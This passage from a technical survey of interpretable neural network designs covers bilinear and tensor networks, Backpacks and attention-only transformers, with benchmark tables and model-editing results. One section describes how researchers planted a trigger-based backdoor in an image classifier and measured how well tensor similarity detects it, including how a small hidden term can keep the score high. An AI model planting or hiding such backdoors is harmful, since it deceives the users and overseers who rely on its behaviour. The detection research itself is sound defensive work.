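$$G_i = \tfrac12 P\Bigl[(WG_{i-1}W'^\top)\odot(VG_{i-1}V'^\top) + (WG_{i-1}V'^\top)\odot(VG_{i-1}W'^\top)\Bigr]P'^\top$$

Each entry of $G_i$ is the inner product between one output of the first network's layer $i$ and one output of the second's. The brackets contain two terms because swapping $W$ and $V$ doesn't change a layer's output. After the last layer, the sum of the diagonal entries is the inner product of the complete networks. Comparing two six-layer networks this way takes six rounds of ordinary matrix multiplication, although the tables being compared would have $10^{173}$ entries per output.

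### χ-nets

Dooms and colleagues used this kind of calculation to simplify whole networks. Their χ-net ("Compositionally and Hierarchically Interpretable network") consists of an embedding, a stack of bilinear layers and an output matrix. They tested it on SVHN, a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. SVHN is harder than MNIST, and a linear model classifies only 23 percent of its digits correctly.

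| Hidden layers | χ-net accuracy | ReLU network accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The paper's abstract claims equal accuracy, which is slightly generous, since the ReLU networks do 1.5 to 2.2 points better at every depth.

To find out which directions inside the network matter, one could apply a singular value decomposition to each layer separately. But a direction that looks important in one layer may have no effect on the output, because later layers barely use it. The algorithm that Dooms and colleagues propose, called ODT, takes the rest of the network into account in three steps:

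1. **Orthogonalisation.** Working from the input to the output, it rewrites each layer so that its output directions are independent and equally scaled, and moves whatever is left over into the next layer. The network still computes the same function.
2. **Diagonalisation.** Working back from the output, it calculates how much each direction between two layers contributes to the full tensor, then sorts the directions by importance.
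3. **Truncation.** It removes the least important directions.

Removing about 70 percent of the dimensions from a three-layer χ-net with 256 dimensions did not reduce its accuracy, and removing about 90 percent reduced it only slightly. The next table compares the effective number of dimensions at each connection, a count to which weak directions contribute little.

| Connection | Each layer separately | ODT |
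|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output | 229.2 | 5.7 |

One of the remaining directions is the constant. Products with the constant make up about 90 percent of the first two layers' weight, measured by norm, and multiplying by a constant is linear. The first two layers therefore mostly add up simple image patterns, such as edges, and the third does most of the nonlinear computation. This let Dooms and colleagues compute eigenvectors for the last layer and trace them directly back to the pixels, which produced recognisable digits.

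That shortcut worked because the network made little use of its depth. Going from one layer to three raised accuracy by only 1.6 points. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have more complicated interactions between layers, which would be harder to interpret.

Size also limits ODT, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the width and its memory use with the third. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, a single layer's tensor would have about 1.9 trillion entries. ODT guarantees that the simplified tensor is close to the original, but not that the model's loss stays low.

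### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same layer-by-layer calculation to measure whether two networks compute the same function. Their measure, tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity between the two full tensors, and it can be computed without data. Comparing raw weights can miss a match because networks with different weights can compute the same function, and comparing outputs covers only the inputs tested.

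For a single layer, the score has a simple meaning. It equals the similarity of the outputs of networks $f$ and $g$, averaged over all inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution:

$$\text{sim}(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\cdot g(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|g(x)\|^2}}$$

The averages follow from the weights, so they can be computed without sampling inputs. If each network has one output, with interaction matrices $Q$ and $Q'$, the numerator is $2\,\mathrm{tr}(QQ') + \mathrm{tr}(Q)\,\mathrm{tr}(Q')$, where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

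For example, suppose $f = x_1x_2$ and $g = x_1x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3x_4$, and $x_3$ is zero in all the test data. The two networks give identical outputs in every test, but the extra term lowers their tensor similarity from 1 to $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 0.89.

The similarity score is 1 if and only if the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. That factor doesn't change a classifier's prediction, which is the class with the highest output. In a language model, doubling all the logits squares the odds between any two tokens, so two models with a similarity of 1 could still assign different probabilities to the next token.

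For deeper networks, a similarity of 1 still proves that two networks are equivalent, but a low score doesn't prove that they differ. Removing every redundancy would require the full tensor, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues remove redundancies only within each layer. This misses cases where two networks group the same factors differently. If one computes $(x_1x_2)(x_3x_4)$ and the other $(x_1x_3)(x_2x_4)$, they are the same function, but the layer-by-layer formula gives a similarity of 0. This is probably less of a problem for successive versions of one network, which are mostly what the experiments compare.

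### Finding a planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted one in an SVHN classifier with a single bilinear layer. After normal training, they trained the classifier further on data in which 10 percent of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. The backdoor then worked 96 percent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81 percent.

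They saved versions of the model before and after planting the backdoor and compared every pair. The separation score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them, so a higher score means the measure distinguishes the groups more clearly.

| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
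| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity does best of the three measures that someone could use without knowing about the attack. Comparing outputs on images with the trigger works better still, but someone who had those images would already have found the backdoor. The score for digit 9 alone has a similar weakness. In a post about the paper, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that choosing this digit in advance "would be cheating". They add that one can compute which parameters are responsible for the change, and that most belong to class 9, although class 4 was also affected.

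The method also needs an earlier version of the model known to be clean, and some idea of how much the score changes during harmless training. In a related experiment that addresses the second requirement, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a classifier on the digits 0 to 4, added the other digits one at a time, trained further on all ten as a control, then removed the 9s and finally brought them back. The part of the tensor for digit 9 changed little during the control stage, changed drastically when the 9s were removed, and recovered when they returned.

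The language test used a larger but still tiny model, with 2.9 million parameters, two layers of bilinear attention and no bilinear layers in place of MLPs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained it on about 4 billion tokens from The Pile and compared 101 versions saved during training. The other measures separated only the earliest versions from the rest, while tensor similarity showed several distinct phases with sharp transitions. The researchers say they did not investigate what changed between the phases.

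### Do Gaussian inputs resemble real ones?

A Gaussian distribution covers every combination of input values, most of which never occur in practice. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked how much this matters by training one-layer models to find the second-highest of four numbers. They drew the numbers from nine distributions and compared tensor similarity with the similarity of the models' outputs on data from the same distribution. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight distributions. It was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10, because the models never had to choose that number and many of their weights had no effect on the answer.

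This is a mild test. The models have four inputs, and on six of the distributions they got at most about half the answers right, because a bilinear layer without biases can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$. A language model's activations have hundreds of dimensions and come from a limited set of tokens, so they could differ from a Gaussian far more than these distributions do.

A commenter on the post raised this problem for language models, arguing that most of the measured difference between two models would come from how they respond to random strings. The reply was that this is an advantage, and that the Gaussian can be replaced with statistics from a real dataset if necessary. Fitting the measure to ordinary text makes it more relevant to ordinary use but less sensitive to triggers that ordinary text doesn't contain.

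Averaging over all inputs can also hide a small but dangerous difference. If the extra term in the example above were $0.1\,x_3x_4$, the similarity would be 0.995, but an attacker who could set both $x_3$ and $x_4$ to 10 would add 10 to the output. In principle, only a score of exactly 1 rules out a backdoor.

### Too many terms to read

Tensor similarity can show that two networks differ, and roughly where, but it doesn't explain the difference. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) describes reverse engineering as three tasks: splitting a model into parts, saying what each part does, and checking that the description is correct. An exact measure of similarity helps with the checking, for instance by confirming that a simplified network still computes the same function. Describing the parts is a separate problem, and the paper notes that calling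 a component "a mathematical function" would be valid but trivial.

An obvious way to describe a polynomial is to read its terms, starting with the simplest. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this in 2022 but never published the work. Its researchers Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt discuss it in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Greenblatt wanted to know how models with two to four layers choose between *is* and *was* as the next word. He rewrote each model as a sum of first-order terms for the effect of each word by itself, second-order terms for the effect of pairs of words, and so on.

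Greenblatt found a large number of small rules that partly corrected one another, including one that depended on whether a word was capitalised. He saw no simple way to write them all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's predictions except by training another model. By the fifth order, the calculations had become very hard to run efficiently. He concluded that researchers easily mistake one real mechanism for the whole explanation, when many others contribute to the same prediction.

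When a reader mentioned this work in the discussion of Riggs's January 2026 post, Riggs replied that Redwood had apparently studied ordinary networks, but agreed that the same approach would fail on tensor-transformers because the number of terms grows exponentially. The work is more relevant than that reply suggests, because Greenblatt says the method worked better on "polynomial language models", which made some of the decompositions easier, and that he got "moderately far" with them.

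The layer-by-layer method solves only one of the objection's two problems. It can sum over all the terms with little computation, so the size of the table no longer prevents exact comparisons. But a person who wants to know why the model prefers *was* still needs a short description, and one may not exist. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion ordered triples of tokens, so a person can make sense of even the third-order terms only if nearly all of them are negligible or follow a common pattern. ODT found such a pattern in a small image classifier. For language, the Redwood result suggests that a long tail of minor terms matters, although Greenblatt cautions that findings from such small models may not fully transfer to larger ones.

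### The case for studying these models anyway

*Black Boxes for Low-Stakes, Interpretable AI for High-Stakes* (Riggs, 2026) argues that tensor-transformers could be useful even if they never compete with the best general models. Opaque models would do work that people can check, such as mathematical proofs, and narrow, interpretable ones would handle banking, medicine and the electric grid. Medical imaging networks often have only 10 to 150 million parameters, so a company might accept a model that costs ten times as much to train if it could fully understand the result. A working example could also give regulators a standard to require. In the United States, for example, mammography accreditation began as a voluntary programme in 1987, and Congress made it mandatory in 1992.

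The argument assumes that someone will learn to interpret these models completely, which has not happened. Riggs gives tensor networks a 40 percent chance of solving the full problem and says the main obstacle is conceptual. The algebra can measure almost anything a researcher defines, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, a circuit or a simple explanation.

One way to make progress is to train models on data for which the right explanation is known. Riggs has proposed doing this with an artificial language built from patterns that researchers already understand, such as skip-trigrams and induction. In an early version, *alice* is followed by *sees* 70 percent of the time, *helps* 20 percent and *finds* 10 percent. One of the longer-range rules is *beach … big → at*. A two-layer model with bilinear attention learned this language, and its direct path clearly shows the word-pair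 frequencies.

Two of the four longer-range rules appear as positive entries in the attention table, as expected, but the other two appear as negative entries. Those two still work because the head's output table is also negative, so the signs cancel. Someone who read only the attention table would conclude that the model had learned the opposite of those two rules.

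## How much capability do these architectures give up?

Riggs argues for narrow, interpretable models on the assumption that some companies will pay more for a model they can understand. An interpretable architecture can be worse than a standard one in four ways. It may need more parameters, which take up memory, or more training data to reach the same loss. Each step of computation may take longer, or its predictions may stay worse however long it trains. An experiment can hold only some of these equal, and a disadvantage that doesn't appear in one experiment often appears in another.

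Most comparisons below use loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct token. Increasing the loss by 0.01 increases perplexity by about 1 percent. Losses from different experiments aren't comparable because the datasets and vocabularies differ.

### Backpacks and the transformers inside them

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes and, for each one, an ordinary transformer with the same specification as the Backpack's weighting network. They trained all six models on about 52 billion tokens, roughly five passes through OpenWebText. Their tests included LAMBADA, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage when that word usually depends on earlier sentences. They also used BLiMP, which measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, so guessing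 scores 50 percent.

| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 40M | 31.5 | 71.5 | 24.7% | 75.6% | 0.093 |
| Transformer | 30M | 34.4 | 79.5 | 21.3% | 77.8% | 0.065 |
| Backpack | 100M | 23.5 | 49.0 | 31.6% | 76.2% | 0.21 |
| Transformer | 70M | 24.5 | 52.8 | 29.7% | 80.4% | 0.15 |
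| Backpack | 170M | 20.1 | 40.9 | 37.5% | 76.3% | 0.36 |
| Transformer | 124M | 20.2 | 42.2 | 34.9% | 81.9% | 0.26 |

The largest Backpack and the largest transformer have almost the same perplexity on OpenWebText. Hewitt and colleagues trained each model only once, so a perplexity difference of 0.1 means little. The Backpack does better on LAMBADA but clearly worse on grammar, where it prefers the wrong sentence in 23.7 percent of cases, compared with 18.1 percent for the transformer.

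This comparison matches the transformer in size to the Backpack's weighting network, not to the whole Backpack. The largest Backpack has 46 million more parameters than the transformer, almost all of them in the network that produces the sense vectors. A transformer with the same total of 170 million parameters would be a stronger baseline. A rough interpolation between the transformers in the table suggests that one with 100 million parameters would reach a perplexity of about 21.7, compared with 23.5 for the Backpack of that size.

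The Backpack also does worse relative to its transformer as size increases. Its perplexity is 8 percent lower than the transformer's at the smallest size, 4 percent lower at the middle size and less than 1 percent lower at the largest, while its deficit on BLiMP grows from 2.2 points to 5.6. The Chinese models that Sun and Hewitt trained showed a similar change, with the smaller Backpack ahead of its transformer and the larger one slightly behind. A few single runs can't establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect parity at a larger scale.

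Backpacks take about 1.4 times as long to run as the transformers inside them, and they converged more slowly in training. Storing the sense vectors in a table after training could save some running time, but it would take much more memory.

### Bilinear layers and SwiGLU

Bilinear layers start from a better position because the MLP layers in today's best models already contain the same multiplication. A gated linear unit, or GLU, multiplies two linear maps of its input after passing one of them, the gate, through an activation function. In SwiGLU that function is SiLU:

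$$\text{SiLU}(Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

Removing SiLU leaves a bilinear layer. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) tested this and other gated layers in a transformer trained to fill in missing stretches of text. Gated layers have three matrices where ordinary MLP layers have two, so Shazeer reduced their hidden size from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the parameter count and computation equal. He then fine-tuned each model on GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test language understanding, and SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage.

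| MLP layer | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no gate | 1.677 | 83.80 | 72.76 | 83.18 |
| GLU with a sigmoid | 1.663 | 84.20 | 73.95 | 82.88 |
| Bilinear | 1.648 | 83.79 | 73.81 | 83.82 |
| SwiGLU | 1.636 | 84.36 | 74.56 | 83.42 |

Replacing ReLU with a bilinear layer gives about 70 percent of the improvement in loss that SwiGLU gives, so most of the benefit comes from the multiplication. The bilinear layer also has a lower loss than the original GLU, whose sigmoid seems to hurt performance here. The benchmark scores are noisier. Shazeer fine-tuned each model once, and scores from earlier repeated runs of a similar model had standard deviations of 0.24 on GLUE and 0.42 on SuperGLUE.

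Shazeer had no explanation for these results and credited them to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for gated layers' success as poorly understood. Without a theory, it's hard to predict whether the missing activation function would matter more in a much larger model.

Pearce and colleagues compared the layer types in a 6-layer transformer language model with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. They also included ReGLU, which uses ReLU in the gate.

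| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, the bilinear model's perplexity is about 1.6 percent higher than the SwiGLU model's. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 percent fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer, and with equal training time the difference almost disappears. The equal-time result depends on the software, and Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient implementation could change it. They saw similar results at every size they tried.

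### Removing the gate from a trained model

Training a large model again just to change its MLP layers would be expensive. Pearce and colleagues therefore tried to convert TinyLlama-1.1B, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that had already trained on 3 trillion tokens. Its SwiGLU layers use a function with an adjustable parameter:

$$\text{Swish}_\beta(z) = z\,\sigma(\beta z)$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is SiLU. With $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always ½, so the function is $z/2$ and the layer is bilinear, apart from a factor that the other matrices can absorb. In between, the function gradually loses its bend:

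| $\beta$ | Output for $z=-2$ | Output for $z=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.24 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | −0.54 | 1.46 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |

They lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million. They gave a second copy the same additional training without changing $\beta$. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than this copy's, which makes its perplexity about 5 percent higher, and the gap was still closing when training stopped. The procedure ran on a single GPU and used about 1/7,500 as many tokens as the original training.

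The TinyLlama result suggests that LLaMA-3-8B might not need training from scratch to replace its gated layers with bilinear ones, although Tarasov and colleagues state in their August 2026 survey that it would. A sudden replacement would change the output of every MLP layer at once, but a gradual one lets the weights adapt, as they did when researchers removed layer normalisation from GPT-2 step by step. However, the evidence comes from one model and one schedule, and a small average increase in loss could hide larger drops in performance on particular tasks. The converted model also keeps its softmax attention and normalisation, so the tensor analysis applies only to its MLP layers.

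Even with these limits, the conversion went far better than the attempt to turn SmolLM2-360M into a Backpack, which raised perplexity nearly eightfold in its best run.

### Fully bilinear transformers at 500 million parameters

For *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained four models, each with about 500 million parameters, on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. He trained one for each combination of MLP layer (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear), and compared how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. Models with bilinear attention needed slightly more data, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4 percent more than the standard one.

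Several things make the 4 percent uncertain. Bilinear attention has a second set of query and key matrices, which gave the models that used it about 10 percent more parameters. Riggs tried differential attention, a published variant of softmax attention, as a fairer baseline, but it did so badly that he suspects a bug or poor settings. The comparison also stops at a fixed loss, so it doesn't show which model would be better after longer training.

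The speed comparison is theoretical. Softmax attention ran much faster in practice because it has a specialised GPU routine that bilinear attention lacks, and Riggs adjusted for this by assuming that both take equally long per step. Bilinear attention should be faster for long texts. The compute for softmax attention grows with the square of the text's length, while bilinear attention can reorder its matrix products so that compute grows in proportion to the length, but with the cube of the head's dimension. For a head dimension of 128, Riggs says that bilinear attention needs less compute above 1,600 tokens, but by his formulas the crossover is at $128^2$, or about 16,000.

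In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 Small, the bilinear variants did much worse. Riggs thinks this is probably because he started from code whose settings other people had carefully tuned for softmax attention at exactly that size, though the difference between the two sizes could also mean that the gap shrinks with scale. His overall estimate, a personal judgement and not a statistical interval, is that bilinear attention is between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better than softmax attention.

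Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues write that bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks, citing these runs and Pearce and colleagues, among others. That claim is fair for loss at up to 500 million parameters. Riggs also warns that training such a model to be as easy to interpret as possible would reduce its capabilities further, and none of these figures include that reduction.

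### Transformers without MLP layers

Removing the MLP layers is a more drastic change, since they hold most of a transformer's parameters. Gerber (2025), in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, varied the number of matrices in each MLP layer from three to zero. In most versions, he widened or deepened the model to keep it roughly the original size. He trained every version on BookSum, a collection of long stories, and separately on WikiText.

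| Matrices per MLP layer | Blocks | Width | Parameters | BookSum loss | WikiText loss | Hours of training, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1,024 | 314M | 4.208 | 2.987 | 4.35 |
| 2 (standard) | 24 | 1,024 | 323M | 4.259 | 3.001 | 4.98 |
| 1 | 24 | 1,568 | 327M | 4.292 | 3.077 | 5.13 |
| 0 | 24 | 1,728 | 322M | 4.495 | 3.333 | 4.90 |
| 0 | 72 | 1,024 | 322M | 4.720 | 3.506 | 6.40 |
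| 0 | 24 | 1,024 | 121M | 4.610 | 3.446 | 2.37 |

With the same number of parameters and about the same training time, the better attention-only model had a perplexity 27 percent higher on BookSum and 39 percent higher on WikiText. Making the model deeper was worse than leaving it small. Gerber trained each version once per dataset, on only about 37 million tokens of BookSum and 131 million of WikiText, which is very little for a model with over 300 million parameters.

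*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that MLP layers bring only marginal gains. Its design treats the vectors in a layer as noisy points near several low-dimensional subspaces. Each head projects the vectors onto one subspace and moves each vector towards those it resembles. Each head needs only one matrix, $U$, since its query-key and output-value matrices both equal $UU^\top$. The paper proves that, for idealised data, every layer improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a constant factor. It also tests a version with ordinary heads.

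| Model | Layers | Parameters | LAMBADA loss | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText loss | Penn Treebank loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix per head | 24 | 102M | 4.70 | 25% | 4.65 | 6.03 |
| One matrix per head | 36 | 182M | 4.47 | 29% | 4.22 | 5.08 |
| Ordinary heads | 24 | 122M | 4.42 | 38% | 4.19 | 5.52 |
| GPT-2, with MLP layers | 12 | 124M | 4.32 | 40% | 4.13 | 5.75 |

The version with ordinary heads comes close to GPT-2 and outperforms it on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. The version with one matrix per head, which should be easier to interpret, has much lower accuracy on LAMBADA, even with 182 million parameters.

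The attention-only model needs twice as many layers as GPT-2 to nearly match it, and the added depth makes the model harder to interpret. With 14 heads in each of 24 layers, its sum of paths has $15^{24}$ terms, or about $1.7 \times 10^{28}$. This is about 700 trillion times as many as for the attention layers of GPT-2 Small, which have about 23 trillion.

### Which quantity to hold equal

In *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) explain much of the conflict between these results. They trained an attention-only model with 20 layers and 24 million parameters on 105 billion tokens of synthetic text, much of it step-by-step reasoning. They compared it with three standard transformers, each matching it in one respect.

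| Held equal | Layers of the standard transformer | Parameters of the standard transformer | Its advantage in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 20 | 87M | 0.470 |
| Training compute | 9 | 43M | 0.263 |
| Parameters | 4 | 24M | 0.0055 |

The same attention-only model therefore looks about 60 percent worse in perplexity or about half a percent worse, depending on the comparison. In the last row, where the two models nearly tie, the attention-only model's 20 layers take about twice as much computation per token as the standard transformer's 4. That near-tie comes from two pairs of runs. In a third pair, the standard transformer became unstable near the end of training and finished behind the attention-only model.

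Training length also matters. With equal parameters, the gap was 0.046 after 5 billion tokens, 0.019 after 30 billion and 0.0055 after 105 billion. Gerber's models saw less than 3 percent as much text as the shortest of these runs, so their training may have stopped long before the attention-only versions could catch up. Ndubuaku and colleagues also normalised the queries and keys, which they found necessary to train stacks of 48 attention layers. Gerber used standard attention and had trouble with vanishing gradients in models with fewer MLP matrices, which may be why his 72-layer model did so badly. Normalising queries and keys affects only the attention patterns, so it leaves the sum of paths intact, but the query-key tables no longer give the exact attention scores.

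Tuning can easily change the loss more than the choice of architecture does. When Ndubuaku and colleagues changed only the learning rate of a standard transformer, its loss after 5 billion tokens ranged from 2.199 to 2.305, a spread about 20 times the final gap between the architectures. Ndubuaku and colleagues searched for the best rate separately for each type of model, which Gerber and Riggs did not do.

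The remaining gap depends on the text. On educational web pages, with equal parameter counts and 31.5 billion training tokens, it was 0.040, about twice the gap on synthetic text after similar training. Ndubuaku and colleagues had predicted a gap between 0.02 and 0.05 before the run. They reasoned that MLP layers help most where the context provides little information, as is often the case in ordinary web text. An attention layer can only select and combine what is in the text. If the text is a single token, there is nothing to select, and the entire network reduces to a linear map with one scaling factor per layer from normalisation.

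The other measurements mostly fit this explanation. On SciQ, which supplies a passage containing the answer, the attention-only model scored 74 percent and the standard transformer of equal size scored 66 percent. The standard transformer did better on LAMBADA, but this result reversed when both models were trained on web pages. An earlier prediction that the gap would be largest when models recite memorised answers was also wrong.

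### The largest models so far

No design has a published language model of more than about one billion parameters, apart from the slightly larger TinyLlama conversion. These appear to be the largest as of late 2026:

| Design | Largest language model |
|---|---|
| Backpack | Weighting network of 762 million parameters, plus sense vectors |
| Attention-only transformer | 322 million parameters |
| Bilinear-MLP transformer | About 500 million trained from scratch, 1.1 billion by conversion |
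| Fully bilinear transformer | About 500 million parameters |

According to Tarasov and colleagues, production models typically have tens to hundreds of billions of parameters. These models generally use gated MLP layers with an activation function. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that Qwen3's dense models use SwiGLU and Gemma uses GeGLU, which has GELU in the gate. Bilinear layers only remove the activation function, so they are the smallest departure from current practice. A Backpack or an attention-only model would need a different overall structure.

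### What equal loss leaves open

Two models with the same loss can still differ in ability, as the largest Backpack and the transformer it is compared with do on grammar. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), replacing the standard MLP layer with ReGLU in a model with 223 million parameters lowered the loss from 1.865 to 1.832, but the score on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, also fell, from 24.6 to 22.0.

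One reason is that loss is an average over all tokens. In the data that Ndubuaku and colleagues analysed, the questions that open each document make up 5.8 percent of the tokens. After the longest training, the attention-only model's loss on those tokens was 0.038 higher than the standard model's, which adds about 0.002 to the overall average. If success on a reasoning problem depends on a similarly small share of tokens, such as those that state an intermediate result, a model could get many of them wrong and still have a competitive loss.

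Instruction following is even further from what these experiments measure, because it usually depends on additional training after the model has learned to predict text. Gerber suggests fine-tuning his models and testing them on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, to see whether the differences in loss carry over. Such a test might not reveal much about very small models. When Ndubuaku and colleagues tested both kinds of model, they scored no better than chance on all the benchmarks except LAMBADA and SciQ.

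## What happens when the readable parts are edited by hand?

The main argument for accepting these costs is that the readable parts can be edited. By editing their 170-million-parameter Backpack, Hewitt and colleagues weakened a gender stereotype, steered the model towards a topic and replaced a fact. All three edits were proofs of concept on a single trained model. Researchers working with bilinear networks have so far intervened mainly on image classifiers and a game-playing agent.

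### Removing a gender stereotype

Hewitt and colleagues found that sense 10 of profession words such as *nurse*, *CEO* and *teacher* often favours the stereotypical pronoun. To reduce the bias, they multiplied that sense vector by a number below 1 or set it to zero, without changing the rest of the model.

They tested the edit on 40 nouns from WinoBias, a dataset for studying gender bias, in short prompts such as "My CEO said that" and "I really liked my nurse. In fact,". None of the prompts states the person's gender, so *he*, *she* and *they* are all acceptable. Their measure is the ratio that Sun and Hewitt later used for Chinese, averaged over all the prompts:

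$$\text{bias ratio} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\frac{p(\textit{he})}{p(\textit{she})},\ \frac{p(\textit{she})}{p(\textit{he})}\right)\right]$$

An unbiased model would score 1. Because the formula always takes the larger ratio, a bias towards *he* in one prompt can't cancel a bias towards *she* in another.

For comparison, they edited a 124-million-parameter transformer. They estimated a gender direction by subtracting the embedding of *she* from that of *he*, then removed it from each profession's embedding. In both models, they also tried fitting how much to remove separately for each profession, using a different set of prompts.

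| Model and edit | Bias ratio | Reduction as reported | Reduction in the ratio itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | | |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 5% | 4% |
| Transformer, fitted amount removed | 7.02 | 0% | 0% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | | |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 44% | 34% |
| Backpack, fitted amount removed | 2.16 | 65% | 50% |

The reported percentages are reductions in the ratio's excess above its ideal value of 1. Removing sense 10 lowers this excess by 44 percent, from 3.34 to 1.88, and the fitted edit lowers it by 65 percent, to 1.16. Even after the fitted edit, one pronoun is on average about twice as likely as the other. The average is sensitive to extreme cases. If nine prompts had a ratio of 2 and a tenth had a ratio of 20, the average would be 3.8, so a large improvement in the average could come from a few strongly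 stereotyped nouns.

The fitted edit does better than full removal, so removing all of sense 10 can't be the best choice for every profession. The edit also has side effects. It slightly raises the probability of *they* relative to *he* and *she*. Sense 10 of *developer* lowers the scores of *corruption* and *HR* about as much as it lowers the score of *she*, so removing the sense makes those words more likely too.

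The percentages make the comparison with the transformer look more informative than it is. The unedited Backpack was already less biased than the edited transformer, and Hewitt and colleagues have no strong hypothesis about why. Lower bias doesn't seem to be a general property of Backpacks. Sun and Hewitt's Chinese transformer had a bias ratio of 2.45 for *teacher*, lower than their Backpack's even after the Backpack was edited. For *soldier*, removing the gender direction from the transformer's embedding lowered the ratio by about a fifth, from 70.32 to 55.55, while removing one sense from the Backpack lowered it by almost two thirds.

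The transformer edit is also a weak baseline. It estimates gender from one pair of words and changes only the input embedding, leaving the 12 layers that process it unchanged. Stronger methods change those layers. *BiasEdit* (2025), for example, trains editor networks that adjust a model's weights until it treats stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences equally, with a second loss term that penalises changes to unrelated predictions. A fair test of the Backpack would compare sense removal with a method like this.

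### Steering towards a topic

To steer a Backpack, a user supplies a few words, such as *arts* and *culture*. The method then works in three steps:

1. It scores each of the model's 804,112 sense vectors by how strongly the vector favours the supplied words, compared with the token it favours most.
2. It multiplies the contributions of the highest-scoring senses. At the strongest setting, the top 20 percent count 3.3 times as much as usual and the next 20 percent count 3 times as much. The rest stay the same.
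3. As the model writes, it lowers each multiplier back towards 1 once the words that the sense favours have appeared in the text.

The multipliers are positive, so every sense still raises the logits of the same tokens as before, but the weights for a sense number no longer sum to one. The edited model's logits can therefore be larger than the unedited model's, which tends to make the edited model's predictions more confident.

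Hewitt and colleagues compared rescaling sense vectors with PPLM, a method for ordinary transformers that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*. A transformer stores key and value vectors for the text so far, and PPLM changes these vectors before each new token. It runs the model, computes the gradient for making the topic words more likely, and moves the stored vectors in that direction in 3 to 10 small steps. It then runs the model again with the changed vectors. A penalty keeps the new predictions close to the original ones, because otherwise the text soon becomes unrealistic. These extra passes make PPLM considerably slower than rescaling sense vectors.

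For each setting, Hewitt and colleagues generated 500 texts on each of 17 topics. A separate classifier decided whether each text was on topic. They measured quality with MAUVE, a score of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with a maximum of 1.

| Model and setting | Texts on topic | Supplied words as a share of the text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unchanged | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
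| PPLM, step size 0.04 | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| PPLM, step size 0.05 | 30.3% | 5.5% | 0.62 |
| PPLM, step size 0.06 | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| PPLM, step size 0.07 | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unchanged | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack, strength 1 | 12.1% | 0.2% | 0.91 |
| Backpack, strength 2 | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strength 3 | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

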